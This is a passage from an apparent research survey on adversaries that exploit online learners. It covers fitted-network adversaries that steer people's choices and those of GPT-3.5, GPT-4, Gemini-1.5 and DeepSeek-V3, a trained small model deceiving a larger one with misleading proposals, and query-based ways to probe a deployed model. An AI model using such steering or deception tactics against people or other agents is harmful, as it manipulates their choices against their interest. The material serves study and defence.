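*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a near-optimal plan for an opponent facing Hedge. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend this result to a broad class of deterministic mean-based learners. The opponent falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round, even if it may use mixed strategies.

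The proof uses games in which the opponent must repeatedly make one of the learner's actions attractive and then collect a reward from it. Some choices are incompatible, and combining them makes other actions attractive to the learner, which cuts off the reward. To play optimally, the opponent must therefore find a large set of compatible choices, which is a well-known hard problem.

This result offers little protection in practice. It concerns worst cases in which the number of actions grows with the length of the game, so small games like the one above are still as easy to exploit. An opponent can also make a large profit without finding the best plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing* lists as an open problem how much random changes to the payoffs would help the opponent.

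The opponent's best plan also depends on the learner's algorithm. Committing to the Stackelberg strategy is best against a learner with low swap regret, but may not be against one with only low ordinary regret. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) therefore studies an opponent that receives advice about which algorithm the learner uses.

### Smaller gains in zero-sum games

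In a zero-sum game, the opponent can earn more than the value of the game, but the excess is at most the learner's regret. For example, under the favourite-penalising rule, the adversary took 139 from Hedge over 25 rounds. This was 14 more than the 125 it could guarantee, which is within Hedge's regret of 19.

*No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies against a class of learners that includes Hedge, and shows that these strategies force regret of at least order 1/η or ηT, whichever is larger, with constants that depend on the game. Hedge's regret bound has the same two terms. Both are of order √T when the step size η is of order 1/√T.

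Noise in the learner's records does not reliably prevent this exploitation. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) adds random errors to the learner's payoff totals, which the opponent never sees, and lets the step size shrink during the game. The opponent can still gain a surplus of order √T when the errors have zero mean and finite variance, provided that it can exploit the learner's average long-run response. If it cannot, it can sometimes exploit the learner's movements instead by alternating around its own safe strategy.

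### Could an opponent do this to a language model?

Park and colleagues found that language models often explain their choices by summing or averaging past results, which resembles mean-based play. But their actual play may differ, because a model that describes averages in its reasoning can still give a sizeable probability to an action with worse past results, or weight recent rounds more heavily.

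No published experiment appears to have tested a language model against an opponent that builds up a favourable average for it and then changes its play to exploit it. A short version of the game above would be enough for a first test. With 12 rounds of Top followed by 12 of Bottom, a learner that started with Left and always played the action with the best total so far would play Right in the last ten rounds, and the opponent would earn 20. If a model noticed the change and moved to Middle, the opponent would instead lose 2 in every remaining round.

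The favourite-penalising test cannot detect this weakness, because it has only two actions and its adversary aims only to increase the learner's losses. Training a model to lower its ordinary regret would not necessarily help, because a model that learns to play Hedge becomes just as exploitable as Hedge. This is one reason to train models to lower swap regret, as Park and Ozdaglar propose.

The closest evidence involves a different kind of manipulation, through messages, so it reveals little about how models use averages. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to play the game Trust-and-Split against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The small model's reward rose during training while the large model's fell, because the large model accepted misleading proposals. A similar experiment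 against GPT-5 nano had much the same result. Both large models ran with low reasoning effort. When trained the same way against agents with a policy similar to tit-for-tat, the small model failed to exploit them and learned to cooperate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) is related research on agents that influence how others learn.

There is also a theoretical argument that language models could avoid this exploitation. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, agents that infer the opponent's strategy from its past moves and plan against it eventually play close to a best response. Such an agent could work out that the opponent had switched to Bottom. But it may adapt too late in a game where the opponent switches only once, and the argument depends on the model actually reasoning this way.

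Language models can also be the opponent. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), untrained pricing agents earned high profits against standard learning algorithms, which set erratic prices during early exploration. Against simple rules that undercut a rival's price, the agents set high prices, and the rules' responses kept prices well above cost.

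## Adversaries trained to steer the choices of people and language models

The adversaries above knew what kind of algorithm they faced. Nobody can write down the algorithm a person uses, but an adversary can learn to predict people from records of their earlier choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained adversaries this way and used them to steer people towards an action picked in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, applied the method to four language models.

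### A fitted model in place of the probabilities

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers record people playing a game under ordinary conditions, with no adversary.
2. They train a small recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state after every round, to predict each person's next choice from that person's past choices and rewards.
3. They freeze this network and train a second one, the adversary, in a large number of simulated games against it. The adversary scores whenever the fitted network takes the target action.
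4. In the real experiment, a new person makes the choices. The fitted network follows the game and passes its internal state and predicted probabilities to the adversary, which sets the rewards.

The adversary can't see the mixed strategy p_t, so it uses the predicted probabilities instead. The fitted network also predicts how a reward now will change choices many rounds later, so the adversary can practise on it. The favourite-penalising rule doesn't need this forecast because it uses only the current round.

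In the main experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, a person chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice, a smiling face meant a reward of one cent and a sad face meant no reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not reward only the target square. The adversary was adaptive, since it saw only past choices.

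The team first tried the method on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They trained the adversary without specifying the algorithm it faced, and the Q-learners chose the target 73.4% of the time. The fitted network chose it 73.8% of the time, so it was a nearly perfect substitute for the Q-learners.

For people, the team fitted the network to data on 484 players from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They then recruited 157 new participants online, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had favoured neither square and 76.4% in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the lower figure than in simulation may be due to differences between the two groups of people. The adversary may also have pushed people into situations that were rare in the original data, where the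 network's predictions were worse. To limit this problem, the team kept the network to at most ten internal units.

The adversary mainly worked by wasting the other square's rewards. It rewarded the target several times in a row until the player seemed settled, then assigned rewards to the other square in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it. Meanwhile it rewarded the target only occasionally, saving rewards for later. If the player strayed, it rewarded the target more often until the player came back. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary put a reward there just after they had left.

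### Two more tasks with different views of the player

In a second experiment, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and not press it when they saw another. The second shape appeared in 10% of 350 rounds, and the adversary chose which ones. The adversary was oblivious, meaning it received no information about the player's responses. The team fitted its network to data from 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary spread the rare shape over the whole task but put more of it near the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake.

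The third experiment used a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and may send some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee may return any share of the tripled amount. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee, returning 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The adversary was action-seeing because it saw each investment before deciding how much to return.

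After collecting data from 232 people who faced random repayments, the team trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' totals equal. The earnings-maximising adversary, tested on 209 people, returned a lot at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned more than the equalising adversary or the random trustee. The equalising adversary, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' totals than the other two did. A trained adversary can therefore steer people towards an outcome that is good for both sides.

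### A handwritten rule does as well

An adversary can also steer people without fitting a network to them. Dan and Loewenstein had launched a competition to design reward schedules for the two-choice task, again with 25 rewards for each side. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their winning entry, which uses a few handwritten rules and no fitted model.

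Their algorithm first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that a persistent player keeps finding a pattern. If the player tries the other side, the pattern stops until the player commits to the target again. The algorithm hides the other side's rewards in rounds when the target also has one, and leaves any remaining ones to the end. Two versions steered people to the target 70.4% and 69.2% of the time (69.8% pooled). The trained adversary achieved almost exactly the same rate, although nobody compared the two on the same group of people.

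Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think that people value regularity for its own sake, but acknowledge that they cannot separate this from other explanations with their data, such as a wish for control or a dislike of uncertainty. Their algorithm also makes the other side look worse than it is, because players who rarely try it miss most of its rewards, and this alone could keep many people on the target.

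The best schedule fixed in advance reached roughly 65%, about five percentage points below theirs. If the difference came from reacting to the player's choices, then seeing past actions added only about a third as much as the fixed schedule achieved alone, which was to move people about 15 points from an even split. But different teams designed the algorithms, so the difference may also reflect the quality of the designs.

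Loewenstein concludes in *Towards Choice Engineering* that quantitative models of choice biased people most effectively in the competition. This seems to conflict with a win for handwritten rules, but both could be true if Loewenstein's claim concerns only the schedules fixed in advance.

### Steering without regret

The limit on rewards makes regret easy to calculate in the two-choice task. The adversary must assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, so always choosing the same side would earn 25, and a player's regret is 25 minus the rewards earned. Policy regret against the two fixed choices is the same, because each side gets 25 rewards however the player behaves.

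| Player | Adversary's aim | Share of target choices | Rewards earned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a fair coin | Either | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| Tries sides at random, then keeps the first one that pays | Steering | 99% | 24 | 1 |
| Alternates between the sides | Regret | 50% | 0 | 25 |
| People in the study by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues | Steering | 69.8% | about 25.4 | about −0.4 |

The first three rows are averages that follow from the rules of the game. The adversary can steer the player in the second row almost completely. It places a reward on the target in every round until the player finds one there, which wastes one round on average. It then assigns the other side's rewards where the player will never see them. The player still earns nearly as much as either fixed choice would have.

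The alternating player has the opposite problem. An adversary could cause high regret by putting every reward on the side the player was about to skip, so that the player earned nothing. But no adversary could steer this player's choices, because the player takes each side 50 times whatever happens.

People in the competition were between these extremes. Their average winnings under the handwritten algorithm were not significantly different from 25, so they had little or no regret even though the algorithm had steered them. But they missed the chance to do better than a fixed choice. Those who split their choices fairly evenly (40% to 60% on the target) earned 28 on average, while the rest earned 24.6.

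A steering score also measures more than predictability, because an adversary can steer a player only if the player responds to rewards in a way the adversary can foresee. A player who always chose the non-target side would be perfectly predictable but impossible to steer.

### The same test on language models

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all now old models. In their version of the two-choice task, the model played a space explorer looking for gold coins on Planet X or Planet Y, and the prompt listed its earlier choices and their outcomes. For training data, they ran 200 games of 100 rounds with each model, but only 100 games with GPT-4. Each planet gave a reward with a probability of 25%. They then fitted a separate network to each model and trained an adversary to steer it to Planet X.

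Even without an adversary, the models behaved differently from people. GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 explored briefly, settled on one planet once it had given a reward, and rarely left it. People tended to switch after several rounds without a reward. GPT-3.5 also favoured one planet but sometimes switched later in the game.

People earned about one coin more per game than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about the same as Gemini-1.5. This is weak evidence that people played better, because if both planets give coins at random with the same probability, every strategy earns 25 coins on average. The gap may come from chance or from differences in how the human and machine experiments assigned rewards.

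The adversaries steered the models towards Planet X with much the same tactics that had worked on people. They rewarded X many times at the start, then used up Planet Y's rewards when the model was unlikely to choose it. GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever left X once they had settled on it. GPT-3.5 began to switch when the rewards for X ran out.

An adversary may not need to predict each choice well to steer models that settle so quickly. These models resemble the player in the table who keeps the first side that gives a reward, and a simple rule that rewarded Planet X early would probably steer them nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues did not report comparing their adversary with such a rule, so their results do not show how much the fitted networks contributed.

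### The trust game reverses the order

In the trust game, GPT-3.5 was the easiest model to exploit. The earnings-maximising adversary earned an average of 377 units against it, compared with 273 against people in the earlier study. The players' combined earnings start at 200 units and rise by two for each unit invested, up to a maximum of 600. GPT-3.5 therefore earned at most 223 units on average, at least 154 less than the adversary.

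Gemini-1.5 earned 224 and its adversary earned 205. The total of 429 implies that Gemini invested about 11 of its 20 units per round. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also earned more than their adversaries, which occasionally had to make large repayments to keep the models investing.

An investor needs no skill to finish ahead of the trustee in this game, since one that never sent anything would earn 200 units over ten rounds and leave the trustee with nothing. Gemini-1.5 earned only 24 units more than that by investing. Against the equalising adversary, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested less and less even after moderate repayments, so both sides earned little. People kept investing, and both sides did well.

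Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's flexibility helped it in the two-choice task and hurt it in the trust game, but "flexibility" may cover two different habits. In the two-choice task, GPT-3.5 changed its choice when rewards stopped. In the trust game, it kept investing after low repayments, which looks more like a failure to react. The results show that how easily a model can be steered in one game is a poor predictor of how it will do in another.

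### Would the adversary work on another model?

Dezfouli and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer between learners, though only in simulation. A Q-learner facing the adversary trained on people chose the target 55.2% of the time, and the network fitted to people chose it 58.1% of the time when facing the adversary trained on Q-learning. Measured as the excess over 50%, each adversary had less than a third of the effect of the one trained for that opponent. An adversary that exploits one learner's specific habits can therefore work poorly against the other, even though both learners respond to rewards.

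Nobody appears to have run this test on language models. GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 settled on a planet in such similar ways that an adversary trained on one might well work on the other two. It might do worse against GPT-3.5, which an adversary had to draw back when it switched away from the planet. Testing all four adversaries against all four models for 50 games each would take 80,000 short model replies.

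*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) shows one way to design such a test, although it measures regret instead of steering. It trains a Transformer to play bandit games with five actions and 500 rounds, together with attackers that corrupt its rewards. In the final test, each Transformer faces an attacker that was trained against a Transformer from a different run, so it cannot do well just by having adapted to that attacker. The networks are nearly identical, which makes transfer between them easier than transfer from GPT-4 to Gemini.

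Results may also depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used one prompt for each task, and the target was always Planet X. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-1.5 were biased toward Planet Y before the adversary intervened, so a different label or order could change how hard they are to steer. Planet Y should therefore be the target in half the games. The prompt could also usefully state that each planet gives exactly 25 rewards. After 25 rewards from Planet X, a model that kept count could predict that any further reward would come from Planet Y.

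Training data are also a problem for models that rarely switch planets. Most of their recorded games contain long runs on one planet, so a network fitted to those games has few examples of what makes the model leave. The adversary may then be good at keeping a model on a planet but bad at luring it away from the wrong one. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest collecting new data after each test, refitting the network and training the adversary again.

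An adversary may not need a fitted network when the learner is a language model. A person can't play the same round twice, but anyone with access to the model can send it the same history 100 times and count its choices, which gives a direct estimate of p_t for that prompt. Sending hypothetical histories would also show how the model reacts to different rewards. A fitted network is mainly useful for reducing the number of queries to the model, since training an adversary can take hundreds of thousands of steps. An adversary that only sees a deployed model's past choices, and doesn't know its prompt or which model it is, would still have to learn from those choices, as it does with people.
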